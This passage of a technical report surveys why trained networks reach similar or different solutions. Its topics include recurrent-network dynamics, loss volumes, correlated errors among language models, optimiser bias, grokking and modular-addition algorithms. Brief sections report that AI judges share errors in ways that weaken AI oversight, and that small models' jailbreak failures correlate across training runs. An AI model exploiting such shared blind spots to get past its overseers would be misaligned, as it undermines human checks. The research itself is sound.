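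Another of the team's results fits the theorems less well. Huang and colleagues also compared the networks' activity moment by moment, ignoring how one state leads to the next. They looked for linear combinations of the two networks' activity that correlate well, which is close to testing for a weak match. On this measure, neither harder tasks nor the other three changes had a consistent effect. The team argues that recurrent networks compute through the way their activity changes, so comparing static snapshots misses what matters. That is plausible, but it means the experiment supports the contravariance principle for a kind of likeness that the theorems do not cover.

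### Similar dynamics, different behaviour

On harder tasks, the networks' losses on longer trials varied less. With stronger feature learning, they varied more, even though the networks' dynamics on ordinary trials had become more alike, so similar dynamics in training don't guarantee similar behaviour elsewhere. Stronger feature learning also raised the average loss on longer trials in three of the four tasks, and the team suspects that these networks had fitted the training conditions too closely.

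The measure of behaviour is also coarse. Two networks can have the same loss on long trials but make different mistakes. For example, one might forget the first pulse while the other answers too early. A small spread in losses shows that the networks are about equally good under the new conditions, but not that they do the same thing.

The effect of network size is harder to explain by the solution set. Huang and colleagues compared networks of 64, 128 and 256 units, holding the strength of feature learning constant because widening a network normally weakens it. The wider networks were more alike at all three levels. With the standard training setup, however, the widest networks learned fewer features and had less similar dynamics on 3-channel flip-flop memory. A wider network can do anything a narrower one can, so on the same task the wider networks had at least as many solutions available.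 Extra width also lowers the guarantee in the kink theorem. Something other than a shrinking solution set must therefore have made the wider networks more alike. Huang and colleagues had expected the result, reasoning that extra width helps the optimiser get past places where the loss is nearly flat.

One of the two penalties discouraged weight matrices that could not be reduced to a few dominant patterns, and the other pushed individual weights to zero. Each puts some solutions that used to be equally good at a disadvantage, so it is not surprising that the remaining networks resembled one another. But the researchers imposed this preference, and the memory task itself was no more demanding than before.

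### Solutions that ordinary training misses

If something besides the task makes networks agree, there should be other good solutions that ordinary training never finds. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* describes a direct search for them. The researchers trained a reference network on a task, then trained a second network with an added penalty that increased with how well a linear map could predict the reference network's activity from the second network's. They left out the part of the activity that drives the output, because any two networks that give the right answers must share it. They penalised a third network for resembling either of the first two. For comparison, they also trained 40 ordinary networks on each task, using ten seeds at each of four scales of starting weights.

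One task was three-channel flip-flop memory, in which the network had to remember one of eight possible combinations of values. Ordinary networks stored these as eight resting states, arranged like the corners of a cube, and the activity stayed at one corner until a new value arrived. The penalised networks had no stable resting states. Their activity kept oscillating, and the pattern of oscillation held the memory. In a second task, the network had to remember an angle. Ordinary networks held it as a fixed position on a ring, while the first penalised network used a code that rotated during the wait. In the third task, a cue selected which of two noisy signals the network had to add up, and the penalised networks again used oscillations instead of resting states.

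These alternatives performed differently from the usual solution under new conditions, so they were distinct solutions. When the angle task combined heavy noise with a long wait, the first penalised network clearly beat the ordinary ones, but it did worse than them when the wait was short. On the other two tasks, the second penalised network did moderately better than the ordinary networks when the noise was high. Under the training conditions, the ordinary networks were usually better.

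This conclusion depends on how low the loss must be for an alternative to count as a solution. In flip-flop memory, the penalised networks' outputs had small but noticeable imperfections, so a strict enough threshold might exclude them. The task would then explain more of the agreement among the ordinary networks. With a looser threshold, several solutions work, and an inductive bias must explain why all 40 ordinary networks reached the same one.

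The search also covered only simple tasks, one at a time. Its flip-flop memory task had three channels, the easiest version in the experiment by Huang and colleagues, so under the contravariance principle it should have the most alternative solutions. Repeating the search with 8, 16 and 32 channels would be a more telling test. If harder tasks do leave fewer alternatives, avoiding the usual solution should reduce performance more as channels are added. The researchers themselves suggest trying networks that must learn many tasks at once.

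On some tasks, ordinary training produces several solutions without any such penalty. Turner and colleagues trained 400 networks on each of three tasks, most of which depend on timing. In one, the network receives a "ready" pulse, then a "set" pulse 20 to 50 time steps later, and must produce a "go" pulse after the same interval again. Some networks time the two intervals in separate regions of their activity. Others start a single countdown at "ready", as if the interval were the longest possible, and move it back to an earlier point at "set". Both kinds do well on the training intervals, but if "set" comes much later than in training, a countdown network has already produced its "go".

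The team classified the networks by reducing each one to a diagram of its states and the inputs that move it between them. The 400 networks on each task produced only a few different diagrams, with four main types in the interval task, but these few solutions were not alike. The differences showed most clearly on inputs outside the training range, though the team could partly predict a network's type from its activity on ordinary trials.

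### What decides between solutions to a memory task?

A task simple enough to analyse exactly shows what could select one solution over another. *Efficiency and Robustness Partition the Solution Space for Memory in Recurrent Networks* (Qian and Pehlevan, 2026) studies a network that receives a brief pulse and must output the pulse's size after a delay τ. The output at other times can be anything. A linear network solves the task if and only if its overall gain from the input to the output at time τ equals 1. A network of N units has N² recurrent weights but only this one equation to satisfy, so the solution set is enormous.

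Three reasonable preferences pick out different parts of this set:

- **Small weights** favour a single pattern of activity that holds the number throughout the delay. The input, the memory and the output all use the same pattern.
- **Low activity** favours a chain. The signal starts very small, passes through many patterns in turn, and grows just in time for the output. A longer chain needs less total activity, and the minimum is proportional to τ/N.
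- **Resistance to noise** conflicts with low activity. A memory of size 0.1 needs a tenfold boost before the output, and the boost also multiplies any noise that has crept in.

The conflict between activity and noise has an exact form. At every moment of the delay, the size of the activity multiplied by the sensitivity of the final answer to a small disturbance is at least 1. Adding this up over the delay gives

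activity cost × noise sensitivity ≥ τ²

With a delay of 10, the product of activity cost and noise sensitivity is at least 100. A network with an activity cost of 10 can have a noise sensitivity as low as 10, but cutting the activity cost to 1 raises the minimum sensitivity to 100. The exact bound holds only for linear networks, but Qian and Pehlevan found roughly the same trade-off in nonlinear networks trained on a similar task. Networks with small weights stored the memory in stable resting states, while networks with very low activity used brief, carefully timed bursts.

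Gradient descent that starts from small weights finds the single-pattern solution, even when the training objective doesn't favour small weights. The equation for the task allows other solutions, but the optimiser reaches this one each time. This helps to explain why ordinary networks so often find the same solution on memory tasks.

It also bears on Yamins and Nayebi's assumption that training does not favour exceptional weights. The single-pattern solution has a recurrent weight matrix of rank one, meaning that one pattern generates the whole matrix. Random weights would never have this property, yet gradient descent finds the solution directly. Evidently, we can't rule out a property in trained weights just because random weights would never have it. This example does not show, however, that trained networks are among the particular exceptions that break the zippering theorem.

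Brains may not favour the same solutions as the optimiser. Qian and Pehlevan trained networks to reproduce one summary signal from the motor cortex of mice that had to remember whether to respond left or right. They stopped the training signal just after the cue to respond, and tested whether the networks could predict the rest. Training that strongly favoured small weights did badly, because the networks' output levelled off instead of decaying. Training that strongly favoured low activity made the output decay too soon. An intermediate setting, together with noise during training, worked best. It also reproduced something other researchers had found in the mice, which is that small fluctuations outside the main patterns of activity had a large influence on the animal's choice.

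## Why do poor solutions differ from one another, and when do they not?

The networks compared so far all did well at their tasks. Networks whose training ends before they do well can differ more from one another, because a task has few perfect solutions and many imperfect ones.

Take a task with 100 possible inputs, each of which needs a yes or a no. Only one function answers all of them correctly. A function with a single error can have it at any of the 100 inputs, so there are 100 such functions. In general, the number of functions with k errors is the number of ways to choose k inputs out of 100, which grows very fast:

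| Errors, k | Functions with exactly k errors | Inputs on which two of them disagree, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 100 | about 2 |
| 5 | about 75 million | 9.5 |
| 20 | about 5 × 10^20 | 32 |

The last column assumes that each function's errors fall at random. Two functions disagree on an input if exactly one of them is wrong there. With 20 errors each, the probability of this is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32, which gives 32 inputs out of 100. The general formula is

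average disagreement = 2k × (1 − k/100)

Part of the result doesn't depend on chance, because two functions with k errors each can disagree on at most 2k inputs. Two functions that are 95% accurate must therefore agree on at least 90 of the 100 inputs. At 80% accuracy, the minimum falls to 60. A low loss thus forces functions to behave alike on the inputs it covers. A high loss allows them to differ but doesn't require it, since two functions with 20 errors each could make the same 20 errors.

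### How much room is there near the minimum?

The weights adjusted in training vary continuously, so instead of counting solutions, we measure the volume of weight space where the loss is within ε of the minimum.

In the simplest case, the loss is the sum of the squares of d weights. The settings with loss below ε then form a ball of radius √ε around the minimum. A ball's volume is proportional to its radius to the power d, so the volume here is proportional to ε^(d/2). With ten weights, doubling ε multiplies the volume by 2^5 = 32, so about 97% of the settings with loss below 2ε have a loss of at least ε.

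The loss of a neural network is rarely a round bowl, because many changes to the weights leave the function unchanged. Singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, handles such cases by replacing d/2 with a number λ, the *learning coefficient*, so that the volume grows roughly as ε^λ. λ is d/2 for a round bowl and smaller for a loss with flat directions. The smaller λ is, the less the volume shrinks as ε decreases.

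A network with two weights shows the difference. It multiplies its input by a and then by b, and the right answer is always 0. On the input 1 its loss is (ab)², which is zero whenever either weight is zero, so the best settings form a cross instead of a single point. For this loss λ is ½, while for the bowl a² + b² it is 1. If a and b both range from −1 to 1, the shares of the square that meet each standard are:

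| Loss below | Bowl, a² + b² | Cross, (ab)² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.8% | 33% |
| 0.0001 | 0.008% | 5.6% |

Making the standard a hundred times stricter shrinks the bowl's share a hundredfold but the cross's share only about sixfold. (The rule ε^½ alone would give tenfold, and a logarithm that the rule leaves out accounts for the rest.)

The solutions in a large volume can all behave the same way. Every point on the cross computes the same function, which always returns 0. Training also doesn't pick a point at random from the volume, so the volume's size doesn't determine where a run will end up.

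### Equally accurate models with different answers

In statistics, a *Rashomon set* is the set of models whose accuracy is close to the best. In this report's terms, it is a solution set with a threshold just above the lowest loss. Leo Breiman took the name in 2001 from Akira Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime.

Marx, Calmon and Ustun proposed two measures of the conflict in 2020. *Ambiguity* is the share of inputs on which at least one model in the set contradicts a chosen baseline model. *Discrepancy* is the largest share on which any single model contradicts it. Suppose the baseline is the perfect function on 100 inputs and the set contains every function with at most five errors. The discrepancy is 5%, but the ambiguity is 100%, because for every input the set contains a function that gets it wrong. If the inputs were loan applications,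 switching from the baseline to another model would change at most five decisions, but any applicant could be among the five. Real Rashomon sets are usually less extreme, since a given learning method cannot produce every function.

*Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) studies the probability that all k models in a group are wrong about the same input. This probability depends heavily on whether the models' errors are independent. For three models that are each wrong 10% of the time, it is 1 in 1,000 if their errors are independent and 1 in 10 if they all fail on the same inputs.

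### Do language models make the same mistakes?

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested the assumption on the recorded answers of hundreds of language models. In one dataset, 349 models answered 12,032 multiple-choice questions, most with ten options. In another, 71 models answered 14,042 questions with four options. For each pair of models, the team took the questions that both got wrong and counted how often they had chosen the same wrong answer. The average was 42% in the first dataset, where random choice would have given 13%, and 60% in the second, where it would have given 33%. Every pair in the first dataset and 97.5% of pairs in the second agreed more often than random choice would produce.

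When two models both got a question wrong, they were more likely to choose the same wrong answer if they were more accurate overall. In the team's regression on the second dataset, two models from different companies do so about 60% of the time if both have average accuracy, about 74% if both are one standard deviation above average, and about 52% if both are one standard deviation below. Coming from the same company adds about two percentage points in this dataset and about seven in the first. In the first dataset, sharing a base architecture adds about eight.

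This measure leaves out questions that only one of the two models got wrong, so two models could score highly on it even if they seldom failed on the same questions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that covers all the questions:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracy would agree. If two models are each right half the time on questions with four options, they would agree on 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 × ⅓, or 33%, of the questions. If they actually agree on 60%, their similarity is 0.4. The team calculated observed agreement from the probability each model gave to each option, so two models that split their probability between the same two options count as fairly similar even if their final choices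 differ.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Similarity rose with accuracy on both benchmarks they used, and in all 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro, a set of hard exam-style questions. Weaker models made more varied mistakes, much as weak vision models have more varied internal representations. The count of functions does not predict this trend, because if errors fell at random, two models that were both wrong would choose the same wrong answer equally often at every level of accuracy.

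Newer models also share errors. Engineers often use one language model to judge the work of another, and Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten such judges. This sounds small, but it makes the ten judges worth only about 3.5 independent ones. The standard formula for averaging correlated measurements gives the same figure:

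10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

By this formula, any number of judges with that correlation is equivalent to at most 1/0.21, or about five, independent judges. The correlation was even higher among the most accurate judges, including those from different companies.

Some reported correlations are harder to interpret. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions and found that their errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. Each error is the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Because every model's error on a question includes the same outcome, the errors can be highly correlated even if the models share no flaw. For example, if two forecasters give every event a 70% chance and 70% of the events happen, both are perfectly calibrated, but their errors have a correlation of 1.

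### Why would more accurate models err more alike?

The wrong options in a question may be one reason models make the same mistakes. For example, a question might have a right answer, a near miss and two absurd options. Two models that choose at random will pick the same wrong option in a third of the cases where both are wrong. If both models can rule out the absurd options, the near miss is the only wrong option left, so they will agree whenever both are wrong, even if they have no data, design or history in common.

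*ADAGE* (2026), a test of analogical reasoning based on proverbs, gives some evidence for this. Its wrong options range from near misses to random proverbs. On the Arabic questions, the smallest model in Google's Gemma 3 family, with 270 million weights, spread its errors evenly, as a guesser would. The version with 27 billion weights had an error rate 16.2 percentage points higher for near misses than for random options.

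Mistakes in the answer key would have a similar effect. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found wrong keys in several widely used benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro. When the key is wrong, two models that give the right answer are both marked wrong, and their answers match. If the key is wrong on two questions out of 100, those two account for a third of the recorded errors of a model that makes four real mistakes, but at most 4% for a model that makes 50. Accurate models would then look more alike than they are, though nobody seems to have measured how much of the trend this explains.

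Questions also differ in difficulty, which can make independent models look as if they share a flaw. Suppose that two independent models each get 90% of the easy questions and 30% of the hard ones right, and that half the questions are hard. Each is right 60% of the time, so from accuracy alone we would expect both to be wrong on 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%, of the questions. But both are wrong on 1% of the easy questions and 49% of the hard ones, which averages 25%. The extra nine points come entirely from the mixture of easy and hard questions.

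Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed data from the two leaderboards Kim and colleagues had used, with a method from educational testing that estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty. Once they accounted for difficulty, most of the excess correlation disappeared, and for some pairs of models it went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

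Goel and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion about difficulty. They sorted questions by the share of models that got them right, and found that similarity was nearly the same at every level and only slightly higher for the hardest questions. The two studies may disagree because they define difficulty differently. Jo and colleagues gave every answer option its own difficulty, so their method, unlike sorting whole questions, also accounts for how tempting a wrong option is.

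### Can a hard question be told apart from a shared flaw?

If every model gets a question wrong, the question may be hard, or the models may share a weakness. Jo and colleagues showed that an analysis can easily confuse the two. They trained 57 models to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, including 40 random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. The forests' errors seemed uncorrelated when the researchers analysed the forests alone, because the method treated the cases that forests get wrong as hard. The correlation appeared when they added other kinds of model, some of which got these cases right. Similarly, the errors of OpenAI's language models seemed uncorrelated until the team included models from other companies.

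Jo and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently flexible account of difficulty and ability can explain away any pattern of agreement. The models' answers alone therefore cannot show whether the models are independent, and a researcher must decide beforehand which kinds of agreement to count as normal. On the smaller leaderboard, the team could not tell whether the models were independent or all alike. On the larger one, the models formed two clusters that matched their developers and model families better than their strengths in particular subjects, so some of their similarity probably comes from a common origin.

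*A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (Kuai, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of models drawn from 18 models in six families. For each pair, it used the other models to estimate how difficult each question was and how strongly its wrong options attracted answers. Some pairs still failed together more often than these estimates would lead us to expect. The effect was strong within families such as Llama, but it also appeared among GPT-5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which come from rival companies.

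Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, applied a similar correction to 38 models on ten benchmarks. They also measured how differently the models write by compressing pairs of answers to open-ended prompts. Two texts with patterns in common take up less space when compressed together than separately. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, the excess of shared errors was 0.167 for the pairs of models that wrote most alike and 0.086, still above chance, for the pairs that wrote least alike. The rank correlation between difference in writing and shared errors was modest, at about −0.22 after allowing for accuracy and similarity of meaning.

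Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found much less shared error. Across 24 models, the largest pattern beyond overall skill was a preference for certain answer letters, and it depended on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B. After correcting for this preference, Ali found only a borderline excess, which came from the same small model and two pairs of near-duplicates. The studies used different models and statistics, so they do not directly contradict each other, but they leave it uncertain how much shared error remains after accounting for the questions.

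### Data, design and descent

Whatever remains could come from the way the models were made. Goel and colleagues compared two versions of the Falcon 3 model, one a transformer and the other built on a different architecture called Mamba, with Llama 3.1, a transformer from another company with similar accuracy. They did this before and after instruction tuning, which is further training on examples of requests and good replies:

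| Pair | Similarity before tuning | Similarity after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon transformer and Llama | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| Falcon Mamba and Llama | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Falcon transformer and Falcon Mamba | 0.06 | 0.11 |

Goel and colleagues suggest that architecture may matter less than training data and fine-tuning. The increase in similarity after tuning supports this, and they suspect that developers tune their models on similar examples. But the Mamba version was less than half as similar to Llama as the transformer version was, so architecture may matter too. The comparison includes too few models to establish the size of either effect.

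Researchers can separate the causes in a more controlled way by training models for the purpose. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) built 150 small models and compared their patterns of safety failures. The correlation was 0.984 between copies of one pretraining run, 0.811 between separate runs on the same data, and 0.779 between runs on different data. For this kind of error, models trained on different data were already similar, and sharing data made them only slightly more so.

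Systems built on the same pretrained model can fail on the same inputs even if developers fine-tune each copy independently. *Monoculture Robust Learning* gives a short proof. Suppose that half of all possible base models lead to a 10% chance of error on some input, and the other half lead to a 50% chance. Three systems with separate base models each have an average error of 30%, so the probability that all three fail is 0.3³, or 2.7%. If they share one base model, the probability is the average of 0.1³ and 0.5³, or 6.3%. Repeating only the fine-tuning generally cannot fix a weakness that comes from the base model.

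Models may also share errors because developers train them on one another's outputs. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) cites evidence that when a teacher model's outputs lack variety, a student model trained on them inherits and amplifies that lack. Kuai and colleagues consider such training a main source of shared errors, but their study does not isolate its effect. Public records may not show which models are related. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public statement that the two were directly related. If some models have an undisclosed common origin, an analysis based on company names will miss it.

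### When is a flaw predictable?

Poor solutions vary most where their errors are guesses, meaning that nothing in the input, the training or the design favours one wrong answer over another. Each run will then make different errors. Knowing the environment and when training stopped may be enough to predict roughly how many errors a system will make, but not which ones.

A flaw is easier to predict when something pulls every training run towards the same wrong answer. This pull can affect weak models as well as strong ones. Llama-3.2-1B was a poor model with a very regular flaw, and *ADAGE* reports that smaller models generally favour options in certain positions more strongly. Two weak models that both favoured the first option would share many errors, even though they could have been wrong in many other ways. A nearly correct answer, however, mainly attracts models that are good enough to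 reject the other options. Predicting an AI system's mistakes therefore requires identifying a specific pull, such as a shortcut, a tempting answer or an inherited blind spot, because a high loss alone does not indicate which mistakes to expect.

Repeated training can show whether such a pull exists. Suppose two runs each make 20 errors on the 100 inputs, and count them as disagreeing when one is right and the other wrong. If their errors are independent, they should disagree on about 32 inputs. If they share 15 errors and the other five fall at random among the remaining 85 inputs, they should disagree on only about nine. A result near nine would show that most of the errors don't depend on the seed. Finding out whether those errors come from the questions, the data or the design would require changing each in turn and retraining.

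## What does the optimiser contribute?

An optimiser is used to lower the loss, but where many settings of the weights would give the same low loss, it also helps to determine which of them the network ends up with. Even if an optimiser is excellent at lowering the loss, which of these solutions it reaches can still depend on its inductive bias.

Two weights are enough to show this. Suppose a model's output is a + b, the right output is 1, and the loss is (a + b − 1)². The loss is zero everywhere on the line a + b = 1, so there are infinitely many perfect solutions. Three optimisers start from a = 0.3 and b = 0.1 and take very small steps:

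| Size of each weight's step | Final a | Final b |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional to the slope (plain gradient descent) | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Slope × size of the weight | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Slope × square of the weight | 0.87 | 0.13 |

All three optimisers reach zero loss. The slope is the same for both weights, so plain gradient descent adds the same amount to each and preserves the difference between them. The second optimiser preserves their ratio instead, and the third widens it. The starting point matters too, because swapping the two starting values would swap the results.

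In *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) propose choosing optimisers for the kinds of solution they produce. For example, an optimiser that takes tiny steps on small weights leaves most of them near zero, which makes it easier to delete weights later, although training may be slower. They also distinguish the functions a network could represent from those that training can reach, and arguments about what a design is capable of cover only the former.

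### A network that memorises first and generalises later

The most detailed studies of which solution a network learns use small networks trained on modular addition. This works like adding hours on a 12-hour clock, where 10 + 3 = 1. With 113 numbers on the clock, there are 12,769 possible pairs of numbers to add. The network trains on some of these pairs, and the researchers test it on the rest.

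In 2021 Power and colleagues noticed that networks trained on such tasks can get every training problem right long before they can solve any new ones. They called the late improvement *grokking*. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, show a typical run on the related task of modular division. A small transformer solved 99% of its training problems within 1,000 steps. It solved almost none of the other problems for tens of thousands of steps after that, then reached 99% on them at about step 79,000.

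Both a memorised list of answers and a general rule fit the training problems. The optimiser had nearly finished reducing the errors on these problems after 1,000 steps, and nearly all the remaining training went into replacing the memorised list with the general rule.

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explain why the general rule replaces the list. Their networks minimise

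total loss = error on the data + α × ½ × (sum of squared weights)

The second term is *weight decay*, a common penalty on large weights, and α sets its strength. The error keeps falling as the network becomes more confident in its correct answers. This usually takes larger weights, but the penalty pulls the weights back down. A *circuit* is a mechanism inside the network that produces answers, and it is efficient if it gives confident answers with small weights. When two circuits both fit the data, training strengthens the more efficient one.

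Memorising takes more squared weight with every added example, but a rule does not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the rule needs 1,600 units of squared weight at some level of confidence, and that memorising needs one unit per example. Memorising then needs less weight with 500 examples, and the rule needs less with 5,000. The two need the same amount at 1,600 examples, which Varma and colleagues call the critical dataset size. Doubling α doubles the penalty on both circuits, so it doesn't change which penalty is smaller. This explanation therefore requires weight decay, but the strength of the decay should not affect the outcome.

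The delay requires the rule to be both more efficient than the list and slower to learn. Varma and colleagues tested this in a simulation where gradient descent could adjust the strengths of two ready-made circuits. Performance on new problems never improved when they made the rule less efficient than the list, and it improved from the start when both were equally quick to learn.

### Taking the examples away again

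The account makes the surprising prediction that a network that has already learned the general rule will go back to memorising if it continues training on fewer examples than the critical number. Varma and colleagues trained transformers on every possible sum until they made no mistakes, then continued on a small part of the same data. When this part was smaller than a threshold, accuracy on the other sums dropped to nearly zero. The accuracy curves for different strengths of weight decay almost coincided, as the theory predicts. The researchers call the return to memorising *ungrokking*, and they found it on other tasks as well.

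The network already had the general rule, and no example in the smaller dataset contradicted it. Training discarded the rule anyway because, with fewer examples, the inductive bias favoured a short list of memorised answers. So the amount of data can determine which solution training reaches even when the data fit both, as long as some inductive bias favours one over the other.

Near the threshold, the two circuits should be about equally strong. The team trained 200 networks on 1,500 to 2,050 examples, and at least six of them settled at middling accuracy on new problems. Many others paused there, some for millions of passes through the data, before generalising fully.

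To measure memorisation, Varma and colleagues trained networks on random answers, which have no rule to find. These networks needed larger weights to reach a given confidence as the number of examples grew, whereas the weights needed for the general rule stayed the same size. But the measurements also show the limits of the theory. Results varied a great deal between seeds, and a few memorising networks were more efficient than some that had learned the rule. Grokking also happens without weight decay, though more slowly. The team suspects that gradient descent has a bias similar to that of weight decay, but does not demonstrate it.

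### What newer work has changed

Varma and colleagues explained why a network ends up with a general rule but not how training builds it. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) answers much of that question for networks with one hidden layer. Each neuron's weights start as a random mixture of frequencies. After training, they follow a wave with a single frequency around the clock face. He, Wang and colleagues prove, for a simplified version of the network, that the frequency with the largest initial size and the best match between the neuron's incoming and outgoing weights grows exponentially faster than the others until it dominates.

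The seed therefore determines which frequency a given neuron gets. In a network with 512 neurons and a clock of 23 numbers, all 11 possible frequencies still appeared, and the neurons' individual errors cancelled out. Two such networks would differ neuron by neuron but solve the task in the same way. He and colleagues divide grokking into three stages. The network memorises in the first, and weight decay removes the remaining noise in the other two.

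*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) tries to derive the dominant frequencies from statistics of the training data. Earlier theories assume from the outset that the weights are waves, but the paper objects that training does not have to find waves just because they can solve the task.

Other work suggests that the long delay and the sensitivity to the seed depend more on the training setup than on the task. In *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained 40 transformers on modular addition with different seeds, and some generalised thousands of passes through the data earlier than others, while 40 image classifiers all went through the same stages in the same order. Small changes that stabilise training, such as adding normalisation layers, which keep the activity inside a network within a steady range, made the transformers much less sensitive to the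 seed and shortened the delay. When such features were removed from the image classifier, its runs took different paths.

Sheppard and colleagues shortened the delay by introducing a different bias. They trained a second network, the *unified factored organizer*, to compress and reconstruct the main network's internal activity. The main network's loss included a penalty for activity that was hard to reconstruct, so training favoured regular internal patterns. In the fastest version, which also used weight decay, the median network generalised in about a twelfth of the steps required with weight decay alone. Without weight decay, the organizer cut the steps by a factor of more than 100. These figures count only the main network's steps, not the computation used to train the organizer. Still, weight decay is evidently only one of several biases that can lead training towards the general rule.

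How a network learns can also affect the solution it reaches. In *Same features, different encodings*, Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and Stapleton compared grokking with steady learning, in which performance on training and new problems improves together. They produced both kinds of learning on each of three tasks, including modular addition. The networks learned the same features either way, but how efficiently they encoded them differed by up to a factor of ten.

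### The clock and the pizza

Networks that have learned a general rule may not all have learned the same one. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) argued in *The Clock and the Pizza* that they had found two. Both rules first place the numbers around a circle, but they combine the numbers differently.

The *clock* method adds angles. On a 12-hour face, 1 is at 30 degrees and 3 is at 90, and their sum, 120 degrees, is the position of 4.

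The *pizza* method takes the midpoint of the two numbers' positions on the clock. The midpoint of 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2. The midpoint of 7 and 9, which also add up to 4 on this clock, lies in the opposite direction, towards 8. All pairs that add up to 4 have their midpoints on this one line through the centre, and every other sum has its own line. The network only has to identify which pair of opposite pizza slices contains the midpoint.

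Midpoints near the centre cause trouble. The numbers 5 and 11 add up to 4, and 1 and 7 add up to 8, but both midpoints are exactly at the centre, where all the lines meet. The difference shows in the score that each method gives to a possible answer c:

clock score = cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza score = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

Here w is the angle between neighbouring numbers, 30 degrees on this face. Both scores are highest at the right answer, but the extra factor in the pizza score is 0.87 when adding 1 and 3, 0.5 when adding 12 and 4, and zero when adding 5 and 11. Networks compensate for the weaker scores by using several circles that arrange the numbers in different orders. When Zhong and colleagues reduced one pizza network to a single circle, it got 33% of sums right, and with three circles it got 91%.

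The clock method has to multiply its inputs, which a transformer's attention can do. The pizza method needs only absolute values, which simple neurons compute easily. Zhong and colleagues built transformers with an adjustable setting that ranged from fixed attention to ordinary attention. As they moved it towards ordinary attention, the trained networks switched quite sharply from pizza to clock, and wider networks switched closer to ordinary attention. Every network in the comparison solved all the new problems, so the switch did not show up in their accuracy. The networks also didn't divide neatly into clocks and pizzas, since only about a third of the one-layer transformers that reached perfect accuracy had arranged the numbers in circles.

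For a while this was a standard example of equally good networks that work differently. Two papers from 2025 dispute it. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) describes one procedure that covers both methods. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. Similarly, a group of neurons with one frequency narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and a few groups together leave only one. The number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the size of the clock.

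Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and argue that the clock, as Zhong and colleagues described it, does not arise in normal training. They examined whole groups of neurons with the same frequency in hundreds of networks, and in the saved networks that Zhong and colleagues published. The supposed clock networks contained the same flat disc of midpoints as the pizza networks. A different shape, a torus (the surface of a ring doughnut), appeared in networks designed to place the two inputs side by side instead of adding them, though the disc is a flattened version of this torus.

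This weakens the clock and the pizza as an example of two algorithms, although their neurons still respond in slightly but measurably different ways. The proof assumes that each neuron in the first layer adds one simple wave for each input. The number of solutions also depends on how we describe them. The description "narrow down the candidates with several frequencies" covers all these networks, but we could not work out from it which sums a damaged pizza network gets wrong.

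### Do different optimisers give different networks?

Pascanu and colleagues compared three optimisers on recognising handwritten digits. They used plain gradient descent with random batches of examples (SGD), AdamW, which adjusts the step size for each weight separately, and Shampoo, which also accounts for how changing one weight alters the slope for another. In each trial, all three started from the same weights. The networks learned three versions of the task in turn, each with the images' pixels shuffled differently.

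At the end, the networks trained with Shampoo did best on average over the three versions, mainly because they had forgotten less of the earlier ones. Their internal activity also occupied fewer dimensions. Pascanu and colleagues suggest that the other optimisers move many weights further than necessary and then correct them, which uses up capacity and disrupts what the network has already learned. In a second test, networks were trained on the digits in pairs, first 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on. The final network trained with Adam, a close relative of AdamW, was accurate only on the last pair, while the one trained with Shampoo still had some success on earlier pairs.

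These experiments do not isolate the choice between equally good solutions. In the first, the researchers stopped training on each task according to the test error, so the training losses were not necessarily equal. The networks were also small. The researchers present the experiments as illustrations of a position and discuss two objections to it. The first is that rewriting the model's weights in another form can achieve whatever a new optimiser achieves. They accept this but reply that a large existing model is hard to redesign, whereas anyone who trains it further can choose the optimiser. The second is that a system should learn from data instead of relying on built-in biases. They reply that every training method has some bias, so people might as well choose it knowingly.

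### Two skulls

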